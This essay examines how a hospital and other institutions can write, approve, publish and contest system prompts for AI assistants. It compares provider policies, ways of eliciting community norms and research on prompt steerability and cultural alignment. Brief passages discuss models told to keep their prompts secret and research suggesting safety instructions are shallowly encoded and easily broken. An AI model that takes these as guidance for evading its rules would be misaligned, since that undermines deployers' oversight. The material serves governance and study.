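The rule about tone and substance is easier to apply to facts than to conduct. On the ward, describing the father's treatment gently changes only the tone, but leaving out that his cancer is terminal changes the substance of what he learns, even if every sentence he reads is true. An assistant following OpenAI's consumer rules could still refer him to the doctor, but it would have to make clear that it was leaving something out.

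### What this leaves open for governments and institutions

The rule about facts and the duty to mark omissions do not bind an institution that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI encourages such institutions to follow the consumer commitments but doesn't require it, saying that the commitments may not make sense in all cases. It treats administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions the same way. Schools and universities typically get ChatGPT Edu through such subscriptions, so the consumer commitments may not bind even the Estonian pilot that OpenAI uses to illustrate its policy.

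Objectivity is a default, so an education ministry that builds a history tutor on the model could explicitly instruct it to teach the official account of a civil war. The ministry could also tell the tutor to avoid a massacre that the official account leaves out, and OpenAI's consumer rule about marking omissions wouldn't apply. The red lines would still prohibit large-scale manipulation, but OpenAI would have to find out about the tutor and then decide whether a one-sided syllabus amounts to manipulation. That decision would be hard even for a well-intentioned company, because many countries teach a flattering version of their own history.

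A national government, unlike a hospital, can also make laws. OpenAI promises that localization won't override its binding rules, except where needed to comply with the law. A government can therefore change what the consumer version of ChatGPT omits by passing a statute, although users will then see a notice. If it builds its own assistant, it can omit the same content without passing a statute or notifying users.

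OpenAI responds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. Adults with their own phones usually can, but pupils with locked school tablets and people in countries that block ChatGPT can't. The missing commitments matter most to people without that access.

An institution can adopt both commitments voluntarily. The hospital could instruct its assistant never to change the substance of medical facts and to tell patients when it is leaving a subject to the staff. These instructions take almost no effort to write, and publishing them would let patients hold the hospital to them. A ministry that declined to publish a similar promise would at least have to explain why.

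### How Anthropic's rules compare

Providers also publish usage policies, which bind the customer instead of describing the model. Anthropic's policy, effective September 2025, lists high-risk uses that include healthcare, law and journalism. When an organization uses Claude to give individuals advice in one of these fields, a qualified professional must review the content before it reaches them, and the organization must disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's usage policies forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

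These duties apply to staff and procedures, so the hospital can't meet them by improving its prompt. When an assistant answers patients at three in the morning, nobody reviews its answers. The hospital might have to use the prompt to restrict the assistant to general information, and employ a clinician to handle anything that amounts to medical guidance.

Anthropic also differs in which protections it wants users to keep regardless of what a deployer writes. Under *Claude's Constitution*, the model should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. The father could therefore expect the assistant to tell him that it won't discuss his prognosis, even if the hospital had preferred that it smoothly change the subject. OpenAI's promise of easy access to safety-critical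 information, by contrast, applies to its consumer products.

Developers in several countries now publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but there is little independent guidance on writing them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft published a draft code for its in-house AI in September (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Institutions choosing between providers have to compare these documents largely by themselves. A hospital that later changes provider may lose a protection that it never wrote into its own instructions because the previous provider's model had it by default.

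### Limits set by law, by organizations and by users

Researchers proposed layered limits before OpenAI published its Model Spec. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that companies aligning their models tend to prescribe values on which people legitimately disagree, and that they rely on the judgments of paid raters about whom they disclose little. It calls this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". According to the paper, models that learn each user's preferences would represent people better, but they could also invade privacy, encourage dependence and deepen political divisions.

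Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest three tiers. National or supranational rules set restrictions that organizations and users cannot lift. Organizations may add restrictions and requirements, and individual users may tailor the model within all of these limits.

The bottom two tiers resemble OpenAI's developer and user levels. Kirk and colleagues look to public authorities for the top tier, whereas OpenAI writes its own root rules. Public authorities have a better claim to set limits for everyone, at least in a democracy. But under a government that persecutes a minority, a top tier based on national law could require the harm it was supposed to prevent, and a company's red lines might protect people better. Those people have no vote on the red lines, however, and the company can change them. Supranational rules would avoid part of the problem if states could agree on them.

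The proposal is also a reminder to leave some decisions to the individual. It focuses mainly on the user, whereas a hospital tends to focus on its own tier. If the ward's prompt fixes how the assistant handles bad news for every patient, the father has nothing left to tailor. A prompt that tells the assistant to follow each patient's recorded wishes about information returns that decision to the bottom tier.

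### Approving the prompt

Hospitals have procedures for changing a disclosure policy, with a named author, a committee and a review date. Editing an assistant's system prompt can bypass all of them, because anyone with the password can make an edit and it takes effect with the next message. In 2025, an unauthorized edit to the system prompt of xAI's assistant Grok changed what it told the public.

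A workable rule is that people may change something in the prompt only if they could already change it on paper. The ward clerk who updates the visiting hours on the noticeboard may also update them in the prompt. Instructions about prognosis need approval from someone who can amend the disclosure policy, and that person shouldn't also write them. Okin's demand that a group consult the people subject to its norms applies here, so patients or former patients should have a say in any rule about what patients are told.

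Neumann and colleagues point out that the choice between "must" and "should" can affect how a model responds, and that even an instruction to "be helpful" contains a judgment about what helps and from whose point of view. An editor who softens a "must" to be polite may have changed the policy. The hospital should keep every version, with the date and the name of the person who approved it, so that it can later establish which rules were in force when a patient received a particular answer.

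The committee can approve only the hospital's own text. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which the provider, the deployer and the user each add instructions without seeing all of the others'. Providers can also change their part at short notice, often as a quick fix for a new problem. The hospital should therefore approve its text for use with a named model, after checking sample answers, and review it again when the provider announces a change. Unannounced changes are harder to deal with and are a reason to repeat the check at intervals.

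### Letting users read it

Neumann and colleagues report that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and that many models have instructions not to reveal them. Companies do this to protect proprietary information, make it harder for attackers to manipulate the model and keep safety rules effective. Some providers publish their prompts despite these concerns.

These reasons are weaker for a hospital. Its prompt should mostly restate policies that patients are already entitled to know, so it should contain few trade secrets. An attacker who reads the prompt may find gaps in it, but the hospital can withhold a few security instructions and publish the rest. If a rule about patients works only as long as they don't know about it, the hospital should doubt the rule. Secrecy also conflicts with the contractualist test, since the father can't accept or reject a rule he has no way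 to discover.

Publishing the rules can also make them work better. If the assistant tells every patient at the start that only doctors discuss prognosis, the father can infer little from being referred to his doctor, since a patient with a broken wrist would be referred too. This works only if the assistant refers everyone, including patients whose prognosis is good. Facts about individual patients have to stay out of the published text, so a note that a particular man doesn't know his diagnosis must be stored separately from the general rules.

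Few patients will read two pages of instructions. A short notice on the first screen could explain that the hospital has given the assistant its own rules, name the subjects the assistant leaves to staff, and link to the full instructions. The assistant should also mention a restriction when it applies, so that patients who skipped the notice still learn about it. OpenAI requires this for legal omissions in its consumer products.

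Governments have also begun to treat system-level instructions as something to govern. Neumann and colleagues find that a US executive order on "woke AI" in federal agencies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both do so explicitly. This approach assumes that people can learn what a system is meant to do by reading its instructions, and that adding a constraint to them makes the system comply. The research Neumann and colleagues reviewed gives only mixed support for the second assumption. A patient can still object to a prompt that directs the assistant to speak to relatives before patients, whether or not the assistant reliably does so, because his objection depends only on the first assumption.

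Disclosure won't expose every problem, however. *Position Is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) compared stating a person's demographic group in the system prompt with stating it in the user's message, across six commercial models and 50 groups. The placement affected both how the models represented people and what they decided about them. Users normally can't see the system prompt, so they can't detect or correct a bias that comes from it.

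A patient's religion might affect the assistant differently when it is stated in the prompt than when the patient mentions it. The experiment shows that a committee can't find this kind of bias by reading the prompt, because a sentence such as "the patient is Muslim" looks harmless and may even be accurate. It doesn't establish which placement is fairer, and providers have since replaced the models it used. *Position Is Power* recommends including system prompts in audits of AI systems, and the hospital can start by leaving out any demographic fact that the assistant doesn't need.

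### Contesting a rule

A patient can't contest the hospital's rules by arguing with the assistant, because his instructions rank below the hospital's. The assistant would be malfunctioning if it gave in. He needs a person to complain to, and the notice on the first screen should name one. That person shouldn't have written the prompt and should have the power to suspend a rule while the hospital considers the complaint. The hospital can easily suspend a rule by deleting a sentence from the prompt, but it must check what the assistant does without it.

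Complaints will come mostly from confident patients and from relatives. The father is ill and may not know that he has anything to complain about. The hospital therefore also has to look for objections, for example by asking discharged patients and bereaved families what they wish the assistant had done, and by reviewing conversations in which it refused or changed the subject. Reading those conversations reduces patients' privacy, so the hospital should tell patients about it beforehand. It would also help if each contested rule lapsed on a fixed date unless the committee renewed it, because those who want to keep the rule would then have to justify it.

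Some edits need less procedure than this. A change can go ahead without approval if a mistake would do patients little harm and they would notice it themselves. A change needs approval if it affects what a patient learns or who else learns it. A change is off limits if no approval could justify it, though the provider may not enforce that limit. For example, OpenAI's promise about safety-critical information covers its consumer products, so a hospital that builds on the model has to impose the last rule below on itself.

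| Request from the hospital | Status | Who decides | What patients should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use short sentences and no Latin | Free to change | Ward staff | That the hospital has configured the assistant |
| Decline tasks unrelated to care, such as tax forms | Free to change | Ward manager | That the assistant doesn't do this, when they ask |
| Refer every question about prognosis to the senior doctor | Changeable with approval | The committee responsible for the disclosure policy, after consulting patients | The rule itself, on the first screen and at each referral |
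| Discuss a patient's diagnosis with a relative he has named | Changeable with approval | The same committee for the rule, and the patient for his own case | Whom he has named, and how to change his mind |
| Tell a dying patient that he is recovering | Fixed | Nobody, since medical ethics forbids the deception | That the assistant may refer a question to staff but won't lie |
| Withhold how much morphine is dangerous | Fixed | Nobody, since the information protects life | The information itself, and how to reach a nurse at once |

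## Finding out and writing down a community's norms

Before a committee can approve a rule, someone has to find out what the community's norm is and put it into words. Even a hospital with a disclosure policy has to do this, because the policy, the profession's code, patients' views and the ward's habits can all conflict, and none of them is reliable alone.

### Where to look

Professional codes are public, and experts have argued over their wording, but they also change. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) cites two surveys of American doctors. In 1961, 90% did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Until 2006, the American Medical Association accepted "therapeutic privilege", which let doctors hold back news they thought would cause needless distress (O'Reilly, 2006, *AMA: Doctors must tell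 patients the whole story*). A code copied into a prompt therefore needs a date and someone to check for new editions. Official guidelines may also record only the dominant view and overlook the details of real use, according to Ziems and colleagues.

An organization's own policy fits its staff better, but it is written for people who can see the patient. Advice to find a quiet room and watch the patient's face doesn't help an AI assistant. A policy also records what managers want, and staff on the ward may have worked around it for years.

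Surveys reach people who would never join a committee, but the answers depend on which question is asked. In Istanbul, for example, relatives wanted for themselves what they would have kept from the patient. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, note that people who agree on an abstract value often understand it differently when they apply it to a case. They suggest asking members of a group to rate several possible responses to the same request. If the ratings barely vary, the group has a norm for that request. If they vary widely, it has only individual preferences. For example, if five nurses rate "refer him to the doctor" 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, the variance is 0.16. If they rate it 1, 5, 2, 5 and 1, the variance is 3.36, and the unit has no norm to write down yet.

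In deliberation, members hear each other's reasons and may change their minds. Convening every group is expensive, as Chen and colleagues point out, and only people with free evenings attend. The members a norm would restrict may say the least, for the reasons Okin gave.

Past decisions show what people do when they have to give something up. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* adapts a case from a hospital in Portland, Oregon, in which a daughter begged a doctor not to tell her father that he probably had cancer. The doctor asked to see him alone. The father conferred with his daughter in Russian and said, "Doctor, we want to do what is best." He hadn't asked for the news or refused it. The unit would learn more about its problem from a file of such cases than from most policies. But records often leave out why staff decided as they did, and if a ward has always given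 in to families, its file will show that habit whether or not it was right.

Online discussion is the easiest source to collect and the worst. For *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026), three native speakers of Nepali labeled 300 YouTube comments about emigration, after a filter had removed obvious praise and spam. They judged that 38.7% of the comments took no position. On the rest, their agreement about what the commenter valued was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels from AI models, which had to label every comment, agreed far more, at 0.72 across the whole set, partly because the models attributed the same views to people who had expressed none. A hospital that asks a model to summarize a forum's values may likewise get a confident answer that includes views nobody expressed, and the people it describes may never have been the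 hospital's patients.

### How Collective Constitutional AI did it

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried to turn the views of a whole public into written principles for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but only from people who had already read about generative AI and discussed it. (The two opinion groups in one of the paper's figures add up to 1,094, which the paper doesn't explain.)
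2. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible. That left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement for agreement across both.
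5. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result was a constitution of 75 principles, which shared about half its concepts with the one Anthropic had written itself.

The score in the fourth step multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

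If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Multiplying the two rates keeps a large group from outvoting a small one, but it protects only the groups the software found. A religious minority of thirty people scattered across both groups would hardly affect the score. The effective cutoff was 0.723 because the researchers took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. They did this to make the two documents comparable, so the cutoff doesn't represent a judgment about how much agreement makes a norm.

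Anthropic then trained a model on the 75 principles using Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to pick the better of two responses and fine-tunes the model toward it. Compared with an otherwise identical model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, the new one showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. Because the principles were used in training and not in a prompt, the experiment is weak evidence about what effect they would have in a system prompt, though it is good evidence that a public can produce a usable list.

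The method would also filter out a hospital's hardest questions. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and over the reverse, so the constitution includes neither statement. The question of whether to tell a dying man the truth could easily be left out for the same reason. The remaining principles can also conflict. For the father's question, one principle calls for the response that is "as truthful as possible", and another for the one that is "least scary". Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model, and they write that resolving them will need much more human input.

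### When a group has no single norm

Blackhall and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether a doctor should tell a patient about cancer that has spread and can't be cured. A hospital could have used the answers to write one rule for each group, following the majority.

| Group (200 people each) | Would tell the patient the diagnosis | Rule for the group | People who disagree with the rule |
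|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | Don't tell | 94 |
| Mexican American | 65% | Tell | 70 |
| European American | 87% | Tell | 26 |
| African American | 88% | Tell | 24 |

(One passage of the paper gives 89% for African Americans, a difference of two people.)

The four rules would be wrong for 214 of the 800 people, or 27%, and a single rule of telling everyone would be wrong for 226. Sorting patients by ethnicity, which causes offense and errors, would therefore have suited twelve more people. Sorting helps more in deciding whether to tell a patient that he will probably die, which 35% of Korean Americans, 48% of Mexican Americans, 69% of European Americans and 63% of African Americans favored. Group rules would then be wrong for 302 people, still more than a third, and a single rule of telling everyone would be wrong for 370. These counts assume that people want for themselves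 what they recommend for "a patient", and the Istanbul survey is a reason to doubt that.

It isn't clear which rule most Korean Americans support. The standard error on the 47% who favored telling the patient is four percentage points, so the true figure could be above half. Only 25% of those over 80 favored telling the patient, compared with 52% of younger people, so a single rule for "Korean patients" that suited most people over 80 would go against the views of a slight majority of younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favored telling the patient, compared with 60% of the rest.

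The same people did share a norm on a related question, where at least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. A community can be nearly unanimous on one question and evenly divided on another, so the unit has to check for agreement on each one.

If some members of a group want disclosure and others don't, a rule that follows the majority fails the minority. Asking each patient fails only those who hate being asked or whose answers staff misread. Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking, and they warn that their results can't predict what any one person wants. Their survey is more than thirty years old and covers older people in one county, so no hospital should reuse its percentages, but the case against a majority rule applies to any divided group.

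### Rules, reasons and decided cases

Once the unit knows what it wants, it has to decide how to word it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges, who also have to apply old words to new situations. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought lawmakers don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. The people writing the unit's norms have the same problems, since they can't list everything a patient might ask and have never discussed most of it.

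Suppose a community writes the plain rule "Do not tell a patient that his illness is terminal." A patient then asks why the nurses have stopped taking his blood. The true answer may be that the results would no longer change his treatment. The assistant can tell him this without breaking the rule, and he will understand that he is dying. A more cautious assistant might follow the same rule by refusing to discuss blood tests with anyone. A plain rule is easy to check and hard to argue with, but it doesn't tell the assistant what to do in cases its wording doesn't cover.

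The rule could also include a reason, such as "because the senior doctor should give this news in person, with time to answer questions." An assistant that considers the reason can see that explaining the blood tests would deliver the same news on a screen, and can refer the father to the doctor instead. The reason also shows where the rule is too broad. If the doctor has already told another patient, and he wants help understanding the word "palliative", the assistant can explain it without defeating the rule's purpose. But people can also use the reason to argue for exceptions. The father might write that the doctor is on leave, that his daughter is beside him and that he has all evening, and an assistant that relies on the reason alone may decide that this is enough to justify telling him.

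A decided case guides later decisions by resemblance. Suppose the unit records that a patient once asked whether to renew his passport for next summer. The nurse neither encouraged nor discouraged him. She said it was a good question for his doctor and fetched her, and the unit approved, because either answer would have revealed the prognosis or misrepresented it. In both this conversation and the one about blood tests, an honest answer to a harmless question gives away the prognosis. A reader who misses that likeness may conclude that the case is about travel. As Caputo notes, several rules can fit the same precedents equally well, and judges then have to choose among them on grounds such as justice or policy. They also publish their reasons, which narrow the choice for the next judge. The unit's recorded reason for approving the nurse's response narrows the possible readings of the passport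 case in the same way.

Most of the research on these forms is about training. *C3AI* summarizes an experiment in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made models relatively harmless, while specific principles were better at steering finer details of behavior. Anthropic reports that training on demonstrations of good conduct is often insufficient, and that teaching its model to explain why some actions are better than others is more effective. Neither result shows that a model will treat a reason in a prompt the same way. The model trained on the public constitution shows what can happen when a principle comes without a reason. It declined a request for a very scary story about death, and Huang and colleagues connect this with the principle about being "least scary". The people who voted for that principle may have wanted an AI that doesn't menace its users, but the principle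 doesn't state its purpose.

The unit can combine the forms. It can set firm rules where a mistake would be serious, give a reason beside each rule that needs judgment, and keep a file of decided cases to draw on later for examples in the prompt.

### A norm text for the hospital

The following text is short enough for a committee to discuss line by line.

> **Conversations about serious illness**
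>
> These instructions cover conversations with patients and relatives. They don't apply to notes for staff who treat the patient, which give the full diagnosis.
>
> 1. In your first conversation, ask every patient how much they want to know about their illness and whom else we may tell. Pass the answer to the ward nurse, who will confirm it in person. People change their minds, so follow the latest answer.
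> 2. Do not volunteer a diagnosis or prognosis, or hint at one. Patients should hear such news from someone who can stay with them and answer questions.
> 3. Never state a falsehood, and never use true statements to give a false impression. A patient who catches you in one lie can't trust you about medicines. You may decline to answer, but say that you are declining. Help relatives find words that are gentle without being misleading.
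> 4. If someone asks about a diagnosis or prognosis, or asks anything you can't answer honestly without revealing one, say that the senior doctor answers these questions for every patient here. Do this even when the news is good or the patient already knows it, so that a referral reveals nothing. Say that you will let the doctor know they asked.
> 5. If these instructions conflict, honesty comes first, then leaving disclosure to the doctor, then the patient's latest wishes, and finally a relative's request. Nothing here limits information that someone needs to stay safe, such as how much of a medicine is dangerous.

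The instruction to ask replaces any description of the community. The AMA code recommends finding out a patient's preferences before the information becomes available, because a question asked just after a scan can itself reveal the result. It is often too late for that on a palliative ward, so the next best thing is to ask everyone at the start. The nurse has to confirm the answer because the assistant can't tell who typed it. She will also need to talk through the answers of patients like the man in Portland.

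The assistant may avoid volunteering a diagnosis only if a person is going to offer it to the patient. The AMA code requires doctors who delay disclosure to follow a definite plan, so that the delay doesn't become permanent. The hospital therefore needs to record in the patient's notes a date by which the doctor will have talked to him. Without that date, the second instruction would help the family keep the diagnosis from him indefinitely, however the prompt was worded.

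The ban on falsehood has no exceptions, because people on this ward lie out of kindness, and an exception for kind lies would permit them all. The ban also covers statements that are true but misleading. "Your treatment is going as planned" may be accurate when the plan is to keep a dying man comfortable, but he could take it to mean that he is recovering. For the daughter, the assistant can describe the medicine that eases her father's breathing in plain, kind words, but it won't write that the medicine will get him home by spring.

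Because the assistant refers every such question to the doctor, a patient who has known for months that he is dying must wait for the doctor to discuss it, even though he no longer needs anyone to break the news in person. The instruction makes no exception for him, in order to protect the other patients. If a committee decides that this is too great a burden, it should change the instruction openly and accept that patients will then be able to infer something from a referral.

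The order of priority settles conflicts that the other instructions create. If the father insists on hearing the truth only from the assistant, his wish conflicts with the doctor's role, and the assistant should refer him to the doctor. If the daughter asks the assistant to tell him he is recovering, the assistant should refuse, because honesty takes priority.

### A draft that fails

A busy manager might instead have written one line, "Respect the family's culture." Few committee members would object, partly because each could read it differently.

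CancerNetwork, an oncology website, describes a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother of two with advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family asks the doctor not to tell her how serious it is. They explain that in their culture the information should go to her husband, who will decide with his rabbi what she should know. When they are out of the room, she repeatedly tells a junior doctor that she wants to be told. She belongs to the same culture as her husband, but the one-line draft mentions only the family, so it gives her no say in what that culture expects. Under the longer text, the assistant would ask her whether she wants to know, alert the senior doctor that she does, and rank her relatives' request last.

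The line also encourages the assistant to focus on culture when something else matters more. In I.M. Matters' *Cultural differences complicate a terminal cancer diagnosis* (2008), two sons insist that nobody tell their 83-year-old mother, who is of Russian descent, that she is dying. Their father died of cancer when they were young, they say, and she is so terrified of the disease that the news might make her suicidal. They add that telling a patient is considered cruel in Russia. An assistant with the one-line draft would focus on the Russian custom, but the sons' main reason is their mother's own fear, which a doctor needs to know about before deciding how to speak to her.

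The line also doesn't define respect. The assistant could say nothing, change the subject, refer the patient to the doctor or tell her she is recovering, and defend any of these as respectful.

The unit can expose this kind of vagueness before any patient meets the assistant. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes measuring how much reasonable readers disagree when they apply the same rules to the same situation. If a share pⱼ of them reaches verdict j, the entropy of their verdicts is

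H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they divide evenly between two verdicts. High entropy is a sign that the rules, or the accepted ways of reading them, leave too much open. The unit could give eight nurses the case of the young mother and ask what the assistant should do under each draft. If four of them would have it defer to the husband and four would have it call the doctor, H is 1 and the draft needs work. Eight nurses can also agree on a bad rule, particularly if they trained at the same school, so a few of the eight should be former patients.

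## Stating the norms in the system prompt

Once the committee has approved its five instructions on serious illness, adding them to the system prompt takes a minute. Each instruction makes some responses more likely and others less likely, but unlike a line of code, it doesn't work the same way every time. Its effect depends on what the model would have done without it.

### How an instruction changes the odds

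Suppose the father asks whether he is going to get better, and the assistant will either refer him to the doctor (y₁) or answer him directly (y₂). The hospital's text c multiplies the odds of a referral by some factor k:

P(y₁ | c, x; θ) / P(y₂ | c, x; θ) = k × P(y₁ | x; θ) / P(y₂ | x; θ)

If the assistant would have referred half of such questions without the instruction and k is 20, it now refers 95% of them. If post-training has taught it to answer directly 99% of the time, the same k raises referrals from 1% to only 17%. These numbers are invented, and k changes from one message to the next, but the example shows how an instruction can work for one norm and fail for another that is just as clear.

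The user's messages can also weaken the instruction's effect. The model learns in training to give the hospital's text priority, but it doesn't always do so. After forty messages about football, the hospital's page is a small part of what the model is reading. If the father writes that his doctor has told him everything and he only wants to go over it again, a direct answer becomes more likely, even though the fourth instruction covers exactly this case.

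### Habits that yield in one direction

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a prompt can move a model from its starting point. They took a trait such as conscientiousness, put k statements typical of it into the system prompt as principles, and asked the model whether it would say various other statements. Their steerability index for the positive direction is

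γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p is the distribution of the model's answers without the statements, and pₖ is the distribution with them. The extremes p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions in which every answer goes fully one way or the other. W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index is the progress the prompt made toward the goal, as a share of the distance between the extremes. With yes-or-no answers, it is the proportion of answers that fit the goal with the prompt minus the proportion without it. For example, a model that gives conscientious answers 70% of the time without the prompt and 90% with it scores 0.2. A prompt that moves answers away from the goal gets a negative score.

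More statements generally moved the models further, but the gains leveled off, sooner in the more advanced models. Many models did not start out neutral, and they often moved more easily in one direction than the other. For example, many moved further away from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, than toward it. Some resisted positive steering on certain traits altogether. Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic, because a model that already gives 90% positive answers can rise by at most 10 percentage points but fall by up to 90.

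The models were small and are now old, and a yes-or-no answer about a sentence is weak evidence of how an assistant would treat a patient. But the asymmetry matters to anyone writing norms. If one ward wants its assistant to be more reticent about prognosis and another wants it to be blunter, they are trying to change the same default behavior in opposite directions, so one ward's success with its prompt is little evidence that the other will succeed.

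### What changes inside the model

The kind of instruction also seems to matter. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the one below. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much a system prompt changes the pattern of numbers in each layer. They ran 17 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 100 general questions, using 20 short system prompts. They scored how similar each layer's patterns were with and without the prompt, where 1 means the same pattern, and counted a layer as changed if its score fell below 0.95.

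Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a character or profession changed 50.3% of the layers on average. Prompts about output format changed 44.5%, and those that restricted the subject changed 26.2%. Safety prompts, which told the model what to refuse, changed 7.3%, which is not significantly different from the 4.9% for prompts with almost no content. The three largest models showed the same gap between character prompts and safety prompts. A simple classifier could identify from any layer which kind of prompt the model had read, with 98% accuracy on average. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register a safety instruction without acting on it deeply, and they think this helps explain why users can so often get models to break such rules.

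That conclusion goes further than the experiment. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and creative writing, where a rule about refusing would seldom apply. Usama and Chang also found that "You have no restrictions" changed nearly the same layers by nearly the same amounts as the restrictive prompts did, but they measured only how much each layer changed, not in which direction, so the two kinds of prompt could still have opposite effects. They did show that their measure is related to the model's output, though they tested this on format rather than refusals. In 16 of the 17 models, undoing the prompt's effect in the five most-changed layers altered the answers to coding questions more than undoing it in the five least-changed ones.

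If the ward's prompt opens by telling the assistant to act as a kind, unhurried nurse, the assistant's manner will change from the first reply, and a committee that samples a few replies may wrongly assume that the rest of the prompt is working too. The committee can check a prohibition only by sending messages likely to make the assistant break it. The ward also has to repeat this check on each model it considers, because the same 20 prompts changed under 4% of the layers in one model and 69% in another.

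### Naming a group

A prompt can name a group, as in "Answer as a nurse in Istanbul would", or describe conduct, as in "Do not volunteer a diagnosis." If it only names the group, the model has to supply the norms from its training.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the first approach on five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, which they added in a later version of the paper. Each model answered ten questions from international surveys on topics such as trust, religion and respect for authority. The researchers plotted the answers on a map of cultural values with two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular. All five models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Then, for each of 107 countries and territories, the researchers told each model to answer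 as an average person born and living there.

Naming the country reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the country's own from 2.42 to 1.57 units on the map. It brought the answers closer for 71% of places with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. GPT-4o's ordinary answers were already very close to Finland's, and perhaps naming the country produced answers based on an exaggerated idea of it.

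Later models respond similarly. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on five open models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, by telling each model that it was a citizen of the country. The average distance fell for all five, and for the larger GPT-OSS it fell from 3.15 to 1.78. Using software to rewrite the instruction and keep the best-scoring version reduced that model's distance to 1.36 on countries not used for tuning. The rewritten instructions beat the plain sentence on four of the five models, though results were still worse for some countries.

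Tao and colleagues averaged over ten prompt wordings for most models, which hides how much results can vary between prompts, and a hospital uses only one prompt at a time. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the part of the experiment without country names on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ten that answered enough questions all landed in the self-expression half of the map, as before. But changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by as much as 2.4 units, nearly three times the average gain Tao and colleagues got from naming the country with GPT-4o. Another model hardly moved. These results are consistent with the steering failures that Khan and colleagues reported in 2025.

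A hospital also usually wants its assistant to serve a Jordanian rather than impersonate one. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of mentioning a country, using 101 survey questions and people from 13 countries. The table shows what share of the original gap between the model's answers and the country's each prompt closed, calculated from the paper's averages.

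| Model | Told the user's country | Told to answer as a person from there | Told to predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

No prompt could have closed the whole gap, because one answer can't match a population whose members disagree. A larger shift isn't always better either, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much a model should adapt. Still, a line such as "our patients are mostly from Jordan" resembles the weakest of the three prompts, because it gives the model a fact but no instruction for using it.

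*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with surveys of 40 countries. Three of the four were better at predicting a country's answers than at adopting them. A deployer can therefore ask the model what people from a given country would expect, have patients and staff correct the description, and put the corrected version into the prompt. The correction is essential because the description may be out of date. The models were better at placing a country relative to others than at tracking how its values had changed.

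Writing the prompt in the community's language does not replace stating its norms. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked their questions in the local language without mentioning a country, three of the four models' answers moved slightly further from those of the people who speak it. But the language can affect advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that, when prompted in English rather than Chinese, models judged the same case of depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. An assistant that talks to families in several languages needs testing in each.

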